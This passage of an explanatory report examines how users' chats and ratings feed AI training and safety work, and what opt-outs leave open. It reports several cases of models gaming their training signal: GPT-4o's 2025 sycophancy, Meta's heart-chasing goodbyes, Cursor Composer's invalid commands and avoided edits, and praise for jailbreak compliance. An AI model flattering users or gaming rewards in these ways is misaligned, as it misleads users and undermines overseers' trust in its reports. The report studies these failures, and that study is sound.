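There is less evidence that reports from users lead to improvements. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026) covers more than 30 public complaints in April 2026 about false alarms in Anthropic's coding tool, but doesn't connect them to any fix. The clearest measured fix came in August, when an update cut by about 85% the number of times that biology questions sent users of Anthropic's Fable 5 model to a less capable one, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*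 (2026). Anthropic credits rewritten rules, advice from internal and external experts, and new training data based on those rules. It asks users to keep sending feedback, but doesn't credit their chats or ratings with the improvement.

### Can a user help with safety alone?

In 2024, users contributed to safety research without giving general permission to train on their chats, though they didn't choose to contribute. The safety findings in *Clio*, the strongest published case for the safety value of user data, came from free and Pro accounts. At that time, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024), Anthropic trained its models on people's chats only with permission, for instance when they clicked a thumbs-up. It could use flagged conversations to improve its abuse detection, but not to train the models themselves.

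Similarly, for personal accounts, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists conversations that the company flags for safety review separately from those that users agree to share. Anthropic may train its safeguard models on flagged conversations even if the user has opted out. It wouldn't make sense to volunteer for this, since a user would have to write something that looks dangerous. But the policy weakens the safety argument for opting in, because the lab already has the conversations it flags. Opting in adds ordinary chats, which could teach a classifier what harmless conversation looks like, and examples of misuse that the classifiers missed. Anthropic hasn't published how much either one helps.

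Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that previously had zero data retention, under which it stores nothing after replying. It promised to use this business data only for safety and not to train new Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company wanted to store the data because some attacks consist of hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, and a system that looks at each request separately will miss the pattern.

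OpenAI claims that its new system can follow risks across several conversations without access to sensitive customer data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September Anthropic announced its own approach, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It uses automated monitoring of records that stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and any warnings go to the customer's staff.

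These arrangements show that a lab can monitor conversations for misuse without training its next model on them. A company that can promise this to a bank could also let people with personal accounts share their data for safety research only. Until it does, a user who wants to help with safety but not capability does best to leave training off and accept the monitoring that happens anyway.

Even that separation is incomplete, because safeguards affect what a lab can sell. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only once it judged the safeguards strong enough, and it made them broad so that it could launch sooner. The biology update then let people use Fable 5 for health questions that had been going to a weaker model. A user whose data makes a classifier more precise therefore also helps the lab release stronger models to more customers.

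### Helping a careful competitor

The main objection to giving data to a trusted lab is that the lab is in the race too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as state of the art on nearly every benchmark it had tested. Conscious data contribution is also an odd choice for anyone who wants a slower race, since it works by increasing competition. Vincent and colleagues had in mind cases like a search engine with too few rivals. They acknowledge that the method fails if a technology is fundamentally harmful and no version of it can meaningfully reduce the harm, which some people believe is true of frontier models.

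Supporters of Anthropic can answer that other companies will build these models anyway, so it matters that a careful one is among the leaders and can set an example. The retention policy gives them some support, because Anthropic imposed it for safety reasons although many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept. But the company later let eligible customers return to zero retention temporarily while it prepared the new system, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed that option after the release of Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic will evidently accept some commercial harm for the sake of safety, but will also try to reduce it.

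Which view is more convincing depends on how rivals respond when Anthropic gets stronger. If they copy its safeguards, that supports giving data to a trusted lab, but if they mostly release their own models sooner, a user who gives Anthropic data has helped speed up the race.

Ratings also carry a risk because people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a lab that rewards approval can train a model to flatter users. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. A conscientious user can try to counter this by marking down answers that are pleasing but wrong, but this helps only if the lab can tell careful ratings from careless ones or checks ratings against another measure of accuracy. A lab could measure the effect of ratings by training two versions of the same model, one with users' ratings and one without, and testing how often each gives in to a person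 who is plainly mistaken.

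## How far users' conversations and ratings improve models

AI companies rarely publish measurements of how much shared chats improve their models. Academic researchers have measured some of this effect using public collections of conversations and small, downloadable models. OpenAI, Meta and the code-editor company Cursor have also described the results of training on their own users' reactions. Most of the reported gains are in tone, convenience and following instructions. There is little evidence that ordinary chats make a model better at mathematics, programming or science.

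### Training on the user's next message

Few people rate an answer, but many react to it in what they type next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, devised a way to train on these reactions directly, without human graders or a reward model. Their method exploits the fact that a model often answers better once it has read the user's complaint. It has four steps:

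1. Take the conversation so far (x), the model's reply (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. Go through the reply token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and record how probable the model finds each one, given only the conversation so far.
3. Give the model the user's next message as well, tell it to use that message as a guide, and record how probable it finds the same tokens now.
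4. Adjust the model so that tokens whose probability rose become more likely in future, and tokens whose probability fell become less likely.

The adjustment for each token depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A_i = log [ P(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / P(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here y_i is the token in position i, y_<i stands for the tokens before it, and the vertical bar means "given". A positive A_i makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

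In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model answers yes in a full sentence, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Given the complaint, the model still assigns a high probability to "YES" as the start of the reply, but a much lower probability to the rest of the sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the comma after "YES" drops from 60% to 6%. Then A_i is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training strongly reduces the comma's probability. If the probability of "YES" rises from 50% to 60%, A_i is only about +0.2. Training can therefore use the complaint to correct the wrong part of the reply without a rating from the user.

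The method also handles messages that aren't feedback. If someone asks the model to write an email and then to multiply two numbers, the second message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations whose creators gave users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the logs. For the main test, the researchers used a subset of about 3% of WildChat, chosen because users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. After they removed chats with no follow-up, about 14,000 conversations containing some 50,000 exchanges remained. They trained four small open models on these, and also trained one of the four on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random.

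| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, before → after | ArenaHard-v2 hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, first version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, second version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 has an AI judge compare a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. The hard prompts in ArenaHard-v2 are mostly mathematics and coding. After training on chats in which users complained, every model improved on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-4B improved a lot, but its score on hard prompts fell by more than a tenth. Qwen3-8B improved on both. When it was trained on randomly chosen chats instead, it gained about half as much on AlpacaEval and its score on hard prompts fell slightly. A typical chat therefore seems much less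 useful for training than one in which the user complains.

Only the users' side of the logged conversations was useful for training. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older OpenAI models had written those replies, and some were worse than what Qwen3-4B could already produce.

### How much comes from the feedback itself?

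Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results from the same kind of data. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer questions from real chats, then trained two older models on those answers. Each older model had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw what the user had complained about, and in another it answered the same questions without seeing the complaint. A third version used questions from randomly chosen chats. Since the small models learned from GPT-4o-mini in all three, comparing the versions shows what the complaints added.

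Training with the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people. Vicuna-7B, one of the small models, scored 6.09 before training, 6.38 after training on WildChat questions without the complaints, and 6.86 with them. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, the complaints lowered scores. Vicuna-7B rose from 26.0 to 28.7 after training on randomly chosen questions, but fell to 23.4 after training with the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

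Users still supplied the questions in every version, and realistic questions may be much of what a lab gets from chats. But the main benefit came from the stronger model's answers, and a frontier lab training its best model has no stronger model to copy.

Praise was an awkward signal too. It was rare, and the prompts before it were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In one of their two datasets, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to make the model break its own rules. A lab that rewarded every praised response would therefore reward some of this compliance.

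In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for user data, arguing that future models must learn from natural conversation and showing that it offers plenty of material. In about 27% of user messages in WildChat, users try again with some feedback for the model, while in only about 1% they express praise. After the fifth message in a conversation, users are trying to correct or refine in 83% of their messages.

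Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote its poor answers using the user's next message and learned to prefer the rewrites. In the second, a reward model read a summary of what the user had liked before and chose between candidate answers. Both methods raised the model's scores a great deal. The researchers also ran each method without the information about the user.

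| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites that ignore the user's feedback | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use it | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model that ignores the user's history | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model that uses it | 77.9 | 64.3 |

On these standard tests, the users' feedback and history added about one point at most. Nearly all the remaining gain came from the training technique and the reward model, which other people's judgements had already shaped. The feedback and history helped more when the test measured which answer a particular user would prefer. The model trained on feedback beat ChatGPT's original replies 52% of the time on that test, against 46% for the model trained without it.

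Kleine Buening and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After Qwen3-4B had trained on just 50 exchanges, that user preferred it to the original model more than 85% of the time. One person's chats can greatly improve a copy of a model that serves only that person, but they may do less for the next frontier model, which has to serve everybody.

Jin and colleagues also report that much of the improvement came from filtering out bad data. When they kept all the rewrites, good and bad, the gain on standard tests shrank to 3.3 points. They also raised the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, but they did this with simulated users who pointed to errors in mathematical solutions. The simulation used a dataset in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps, so the result shows what very reliable critics could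 teach a small model, and ordinary users are less reliable.

### Thanks for the wrong answer

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from users for weeks. Kongsilp gave a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt, a judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp did 127 runs with different judges, a few of them a year long, and added a second kind of task in the later runs.

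When a judge that knew whether each purchase was right graded the model's work, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work and could read the customer's words, its score reached about 52 by day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and was 5 at the end of the year.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge the assistant's success from customers' reactions. One version counted it as a success when a customer who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, so the assistant learned to do the same thing again. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, each because of one to three such mistakes. A stricter version used only clear verdicts. It kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all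 their lessons were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why they fell. Clear verdicts were rare, so those runs learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge had access to the true outcomes.

A customer-service test went even worse, because the customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the assistant had done the job. They thanked it sincerely, and 80% of the conversations the reader accepted as successes were failures. A slightly larger model's score on the tests fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the customers' mistaken thanks explain only part of the fall.

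These are toy models with simulated customers, and in the shop they mostly learned to press the button that completes a purchase. No frontier lab would train every night on unfiltered thank-yous. But a bigger model doesn't solve the problem of users who can't tell whether an answer is right. The Glasgow tenant asked about the rent increase because they don't know Scottish tenancy law, so their thumbs-up means only that the second answer sounded right and was about the right country. A programmer who runs the code a model has written can better judge whether it is right.

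### What ratings did to ChatGPT

The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-known case of user ratings helping to change a leading model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during post-training, the company scores the model's answers on several things at once, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

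Users' reactions misled the company a second time. Before a release, OpenAI tries a new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage patterns. The users who tried the flattering version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt it seemed slightly off, but the company trusted the users' results and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

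OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the signals that teach its models how to behave, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode. In that statement, the company also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI has used ordinary users' ratings to train a frontier model, and these ratings can help to change its behaviour noticeably. It is unclear how much they contributed to the change, because the same update also altered the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it gives no example of ratings making a model more capable.

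### Hearts at Meta

Meta has come closer than OpenAI to isolating the effect of user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Collecting that many hearts takes roughly 100 million replies.

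They then trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety, as judged by paid annotators, the same across all three, but varied the weight on the predicted chance of a heart. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – |
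| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per thousand replies to about 1.28. The replies had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The aggressive version also said goodbye four times as often as the baseline, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, because people tend to leave a heart when they are about to go. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that training raises the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

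Hearts were more useful for measuring models than for training them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions matched the change in real hearts with a correlation of 0.95, so Meta could predict before a release whether people would like the new version, which saves a product team time. OpenAI's experience shows the danger of relying on this measure alone.

### Accepted code at Cursor

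Programmers give more reliable feedback than people chatting, because they keep code that works and throw away code that doesn't. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit while someone types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor announced a version trained on which suggestions people accepted.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average score for showing the suggestion is:

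0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its score will hold back suggestions that people would probably reject.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That makes the product nicer to use, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at writing code.

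Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that each round of training uses billions of tokens from live sessions, and that Cursor can release an improved model every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These improvements matter to customers, but they are small for so much data. The easy gains were probably gone, because Composer had already been through its main training.

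Composer learned some bad habits during training. Cursor at first discarded any session in which the model issued an invalid command, so training favoured invalid commands on tasks the model was likely to fail. Later, the model began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Engineers spotted both problems and changed the rewards.

Cursor also has to keep collecting user reactions, because its method works best on reactions to the current version of the model. Once that version changes, the old reactions lose much of their value. A company in this position depends more on a steady stream of users than on the amount of data it has already stored.

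### Votes at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a ranking of the models, and companies whose models take part can collect the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, tested how much this data helps by training versions of a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. It estimates a relative gain of 112%, more than double the original score, on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena ranking.

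This is by far the largest benefit in any of these studies, but the Arena data gave limited benefit on tasks other than ArenaHard. Part of the reason may be that Arena questions recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, so a company that had trained on December's questions had already seen some of the questions it would be tested on in January.

The researchers call their estimate conservative because large companies have much more of this data than they did. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it, 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit labs combined. But if training on the data mostly makes a model better at pleasing Arena visitors, having more of it improves the model's ranking and little else. The data might still be useful to a company whose customers ask similar questions.

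### Reasons to expect small returns

Anthropic's history suggests that a lab can build leading models without training on users' chats by default. Until it changed its consumer terms in August 2025, Anthropic trained on those chats only with permission, but its models were among the best in the world. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were especially strong at programming. OpenAI had many times more users in that period and trained on their personal chats by default.

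Anthropic didn't fall behind its competitors before it asked users for their ordinary chats, so those chats aren't essential to building a leading model. They could still be useful. Anthropic already had paid reviewers and the conversations that people submitted as feedback, and its models might have been better with more data. Its later request for users' chats suggests that it expected to gain something from them.

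Anthropic probably succeeded because labs can train models for programming and mathematics without users. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or compare an answer with a known solution, millions of times without anyone rating the results. Even Cursor, which has many live user sessions, trains models this way. Jackson and colleagues write that companies train coding models like Cursor's Composer primarily in simulated environments, and that this has worked very well. They find the person giving the instructions hard to simulate. User data fills that gap, so it mostly improves how a model deals with people.

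Chats could still improve a model indirectly, even if none of their text is used in training. For example, a lab might notice that users keep asking its chatbot for help with the same kind of bug, and train the model on a thousand automatically graded exercises built around it. None of the published experiments measures this effect.

Search engines have learned from people's clicks for decades, so they provide a longer record of how much user data helps. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to assess how much additional data improves results. They conclude that giving Microsoft all of Google's records of searches and clicks may have only a limited effect on market shares. They estimate that correcting people's beliefs about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and making it effortless to switch would raise Bing's share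 by 15 percentage points.

Market share is an imprecise measure of quality, however. Allcott and colleagues also found that many people stay with whatever search engine they have been given because they don't pay attention, so better results won't attract them. In an experiment that measured quality directly, economists kept a small search engine's algorithm the same and changed only the amount of data it used. The engine could already match Google for some kinds of search. More data improved its results for rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic they studied.

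Diminishing returns therefore seem to set in separately for each kind of question. A lab that has millions of chats about pancakes gains nothing from another, but it might still gain from one about Scottish rent notices. Still, rare chats probably help a chatbot less than rare searches help a search engine. A language model trained on Scottish housing law may be able to answer a question that no user has ever asked, whereas click records are mainly useful for searches that resemble earlier ones.

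### What one more conversation adds

All the experiments above measure the combined effect of thousands or millions of conversations. A person deciding whether to share theirs needs to know the marginal contribution, which is the difference one more conversation makes. The average contribution per conversation is already tiny, and the marginal contribution is usually smaller.

Suppose that a lab trains on 100 million chats and that together they raise its model's score on some test by 5 points. The average chat has then added 0.00000005 points. Now suppose that the gain grows with the number of chats, n, raised to the power 0.14, the same exponent as in the earlier illustration of data strikes:

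gain = c × n^0.14

marginal gain = 0.14 × c × n^(0.14 − 1) = 0.14 × (gain / n)

Here c is a constant. The last chat adds only 14% as much as the average chat. Someone who contributed 500 chats, all of which the lab used, would raise the score by about 3.5 millionths of a point. The inputs are invented, but even if the total gain were ten times larger, one person's effect would still be far too small to detect.

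The lab probably won't use all 500 either, since it can be selective. If one user withholds a useful correction, another may well soon supply a similar one.

Some people's chats improve a model more than others'. Jin and colleagues found that training on data from 1,268 users, who each contributed a few interactions, gave better results than training on the same amount of data from only 10 users. An extra chat from someone new is therefore likely to improve a model more than one from someone whose habits are already in the data. A user who finds a new kind of failure might even prompt an engineer to write a test that the lab uses for years. Such contributions are rare, and hardly anyone can know in advance that they will make one.

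It is harder to say whether the totals would be larger or smaller for a frontier model. The academic experiments used models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far weaker than those the leading labs sell. Weak models have more to learn from a complaint such as "YES or NO only", and the gains in Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests were smaller for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval. But their method depends on the model understanding the complaint, which a stronger model does better. The labs also have fresh conversations with their own models, while the academics had only old logs of conversations with other developers' models.

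The company accounts involve much larger systems, and they report models that are better liked or less annoying. None reports a jump in reasoning ability from users' chats. This isn't conclusive, since a lab that had achieved one might keep it secret. Methods for learning from raw conversation are also new. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard this data, and in September 2025 Cursor still considered it unusual to retrain a model on live reactions throughout the day.

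The most valuable data may increasingly come from long tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect AI agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge finished work rather than a single edit. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It would also relate more directly to the skills labs are competing over, since it would show whether a model had completed a hard real-world job. Free tiers are limited, so most of these sessions will probably come from paying users.

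## What opt-outs and privacy tiers switch off

One person's chats add almost nothing to a frontier model, but many people still prefer to keep theirs out of training, and most companies offer a setting for that. Training is separate from retention, which means storing the text of a conversation on the company's servers. A company can keep a chat for years so that the user can reread it, without ever training on it. It can also train on a chat and delete the text the next day, but deleting the text won't remove whatever the model learned from it.

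In 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased. From May until late September, OpenAI had to store chats that users had deleted, including those of users who had turned training off. The order gave OpenAI no right to train on those chats, so the training opt-out still applied.

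### What five companies' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study by Jennifer King and colleagues, found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI train on users' chats by default. Some of the six kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to train on children's chats. The study relied on published policies, which often leave out essential details, so it could describe only what the companies appeared to do. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a Stanford CIS article about the findings, gives the companies' motives as improving their models and winning market share.

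The table adds xAI, the maker of Grok, which the study did not cover. Companies revise these terms often, so each row has a date.

| Company and date | Default for personal accounts | How a user can stop training | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Training on | A switch in the settings, or a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The user must choose; the 2025 pop-up had the switch already on | A switch in the settings, or an incognito chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years for training copies |
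| Google, late 2025 | Training on for adults | Turning off a setting called Keep Activity, or a temporary chat | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years if a human reviewer has read them |
| Meta, late 2025 | Training on | No general switch in the US; an objection form in Europe | No fixed period |
| xAI, late 2025 | Training on | A switch in Grok's settings, or a private chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |

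Opting out of training can mean losing chat history. OpenAI and Anthropic let people turn off training and keep their history, but Google's Keep Activity setting controlled both, so Gemini users who wanted to keep their past chats had to leave them available for training. With the setting off, Google still held each chat for up to 72 hours to run the service. Users who value their history will probably leave the setting on, even if they object to training.

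Meta gave its American users the least control. In December 2025, it also began using what people tell its assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change covered most of the world and had no opt-out.

Anthropic, Google and xAI, like OpenAI, leave the text of business customers and paying API developers out of training by default.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

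Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) required the company to get a user's permission before training on their chats, unless its safety systems had flagged them. At the end of August 2025, Anthropic reversed the default, so that it would use chats and coding sessions to improve Claude unless the user declined. The change covered the free plan and the two paid personal plans, Pro and Max, including sessions on those accounts in Claude Code, its programming tool. It excluded everything Anthropic sells under its commercial terms: Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API, whether bought directly or through Amazon or Google.

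Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company extended the deadline for existing users to decide from 28 September to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

Anthropic's new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic may train on the entire conversation, so a user who reopens a two-year-old chat with the training setting on probably makes the old messages available for training too.

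Anthropic also lengthened retention to five years for people who allow training and kept its 30-day period for everyone else. These periods are not quite comparable, because they cover different things. Anthropic takes 30 days to erase a chat from its storage after the user deletes it, and a chat the user never deletes stays in the history. The five years apply to copies in the training pipeline, from which Anthropic removes identifying details. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in future training, so someone who allows training can still withdraw a particular conversation by deleting it before a training run begins.

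#### The pop-up

Anthropic put the choice to existing users in a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small switch for training that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading would agree to both the new terms and training. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) criticised this as a dark pattern, a manipulative design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make.

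The Decoder also argued that the pop-up broke European law, because a pre-ticked box doesn't count as valid consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is correct, but the GDPR also lets companies process personal data on grounds other than consent, including a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, found that Anthropic claims such an interest in its new policy, namely ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. If a regulator accepted that, Anthropic wouldn't need consent, and the state of the switch would matter much less. A regulator might well reject it, since an AI company could claim the same purpose for almost any use of data.

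Stanford CIS called Anthropic's change "quiet", which seems unfair. Anthropic published an announcement, emailed its users and showed them a window that they eventually had to answer. The question was slanted, but users could still see from it that they had a choice. The Decoder acknowledges that OpenAI had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default from the start and had not asked users in this way.

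#### How many people say no

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many users turn training off. Research on defaults suggests that the default setting has a large effect on that number. In a 2002 experiment, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to say no.

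In a service with a million users, a gap of that size would mean 480,000 more people sharing their chats, though nobody had changed their mind. The real gap at Anthropic could be smaller, because private conversations are more sensitive than an invitation to another survey, and the people who choose Claude may include more who worry about AI. Even so, the company's choice of default almost certainly has a larger effect on how much data it gets than the choices of all the users who go looking for the setting.

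### What an opt-out leaves open

A Claude user can opt out of training by switching off "Help Improve our AI models" under Privacy in the settings. Anthropic will then leave both new chats and those already stored out of future training. A user who leaves the setting on can keep a single conversation out of training by making it an incognito chat.

Some text remains available after the opt-out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists conversations that the safety systems flag alongside those that people agree to share, and treats rated conversations separately. The rules for a personal Claude account work out like this:

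| Conversation | What Anthropic may train | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, training on | Claude | Up to five years, with identifying details removed |
| Ordinary, training off | Nothing | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Rated or sent with a bug report | Claude | Five years |
| Flagged as breaking the rules | Safety systems | Up to two years; the safety scores for up to seven |

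Users can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident, and it covers anything they uploaded earlier in the conversation. Anthropic shows a notice when a user rates an answer, doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other chats, and removes the link to the user's ID. But if the conversation includes the Glasgow tenant's letter, these steps don't remove the landlord's name from it.

Anthropic leaves the raw content of files in a connected service, such as Google Drive, out of both training and feedback unless the user copies it into the conversation.

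The safety exception is harder to avoid than the feedback exception because users don't decide what gets flagged. Anthropic found false alarms in its own classifiers, so the safety exception probably covers some innocent conversations too.

The safety exception has also grown. In 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to use flagged conversations to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules. The current policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, also allows their use to "advance AI safety research". That could cover a lot, including studies of how models respond to manipulation, whose results may well shape the next Claude. Still, the exception covers only a narrow set of unusual conversations, which is far less than training on everything.

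OpenAI and Google have similar exceptions for feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. As of late 2025, when people who had turned Keep Activity off submitted feedback, Google passed it to human reviewers together with recent chats and could keep it for up to three years. OpenAI also keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but does not train on them.

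#### Logs

Opting out also doesn't stop a company from keeping server logs. Anthropic's 2024 policy lists what its servers collect automatically: the type of device, the internet address, the dates and times of visits, the links clicked and the pages viewed. A company can use such records to fix errors, but the same policy also allowed Anthropic to strip this "technical information" of identifying details and use it to train AI models.

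Anthropic's training switch may not cover implicit feedback, which a user gives without typing anything. If someone closes the window after four seconds, the log records a short visit, but Anthropic mentions only chats and coding sessions when it describes the switch. Without the text, a lab knows that somebody left quickly but not what the model got wrong.

### Why a company can't take the text back out

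Opting out affects only future training runs. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that a user's data will remain in models the company has already trained and in training runs that have already begun. One reason is that a model doesn't store conversations as separate records that an engineer could delete.

A toy example shows the difficulty. Imagine a model with a single parameter, θ, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number, x, that it trains on:

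new θ = θ + 0.5 × (x − θ)

Subtracting the change that a piece of data made to a model may not remove its full effect, because later training started from the changed model. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number it trains on. Training on 4 raises θ to 2, and training on 10 then raises it to 6. If the person who supplied the 4 asks for its removal, subtracting the 2 it added leaves θ at 4, whereas training on the 10 alone would have raised it to 5.

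A frontier model has at least billions of parameters and goes through a very large number of training steps, each of which mixes text from many sources. The only sure way to remove one person's chats is to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on them and repeat all the later training without them. No lab will do that for one ordinary conversation. Researchers have worked on methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning. Some divide the data among several smaller models so that only one needs retraining, which doesn't suit a lab that trains one large model on everything. Others adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, but it is hard to prove that the data no longer affects it.

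Anthropic's 2024 policy acknowledged this in legal language. It gave people rights to deletion and correction, but stated that these rights are limited and that the process for requests about training data is complex. A regulator can go further and make a company destroy a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in the facial recognition case, but that removes everyone's data at once.

The timing of an opt-out therefore matters. Suppose someone clicked "Accept" in October 2025 without noticing the switch and turns it off today, in December 2026. Claude models may already have been trained on fourteen months of their chats, and opting out won't undo that. It does stop Anthropic from using those stored chats to train new models, which it could otherwise have done until 2030.

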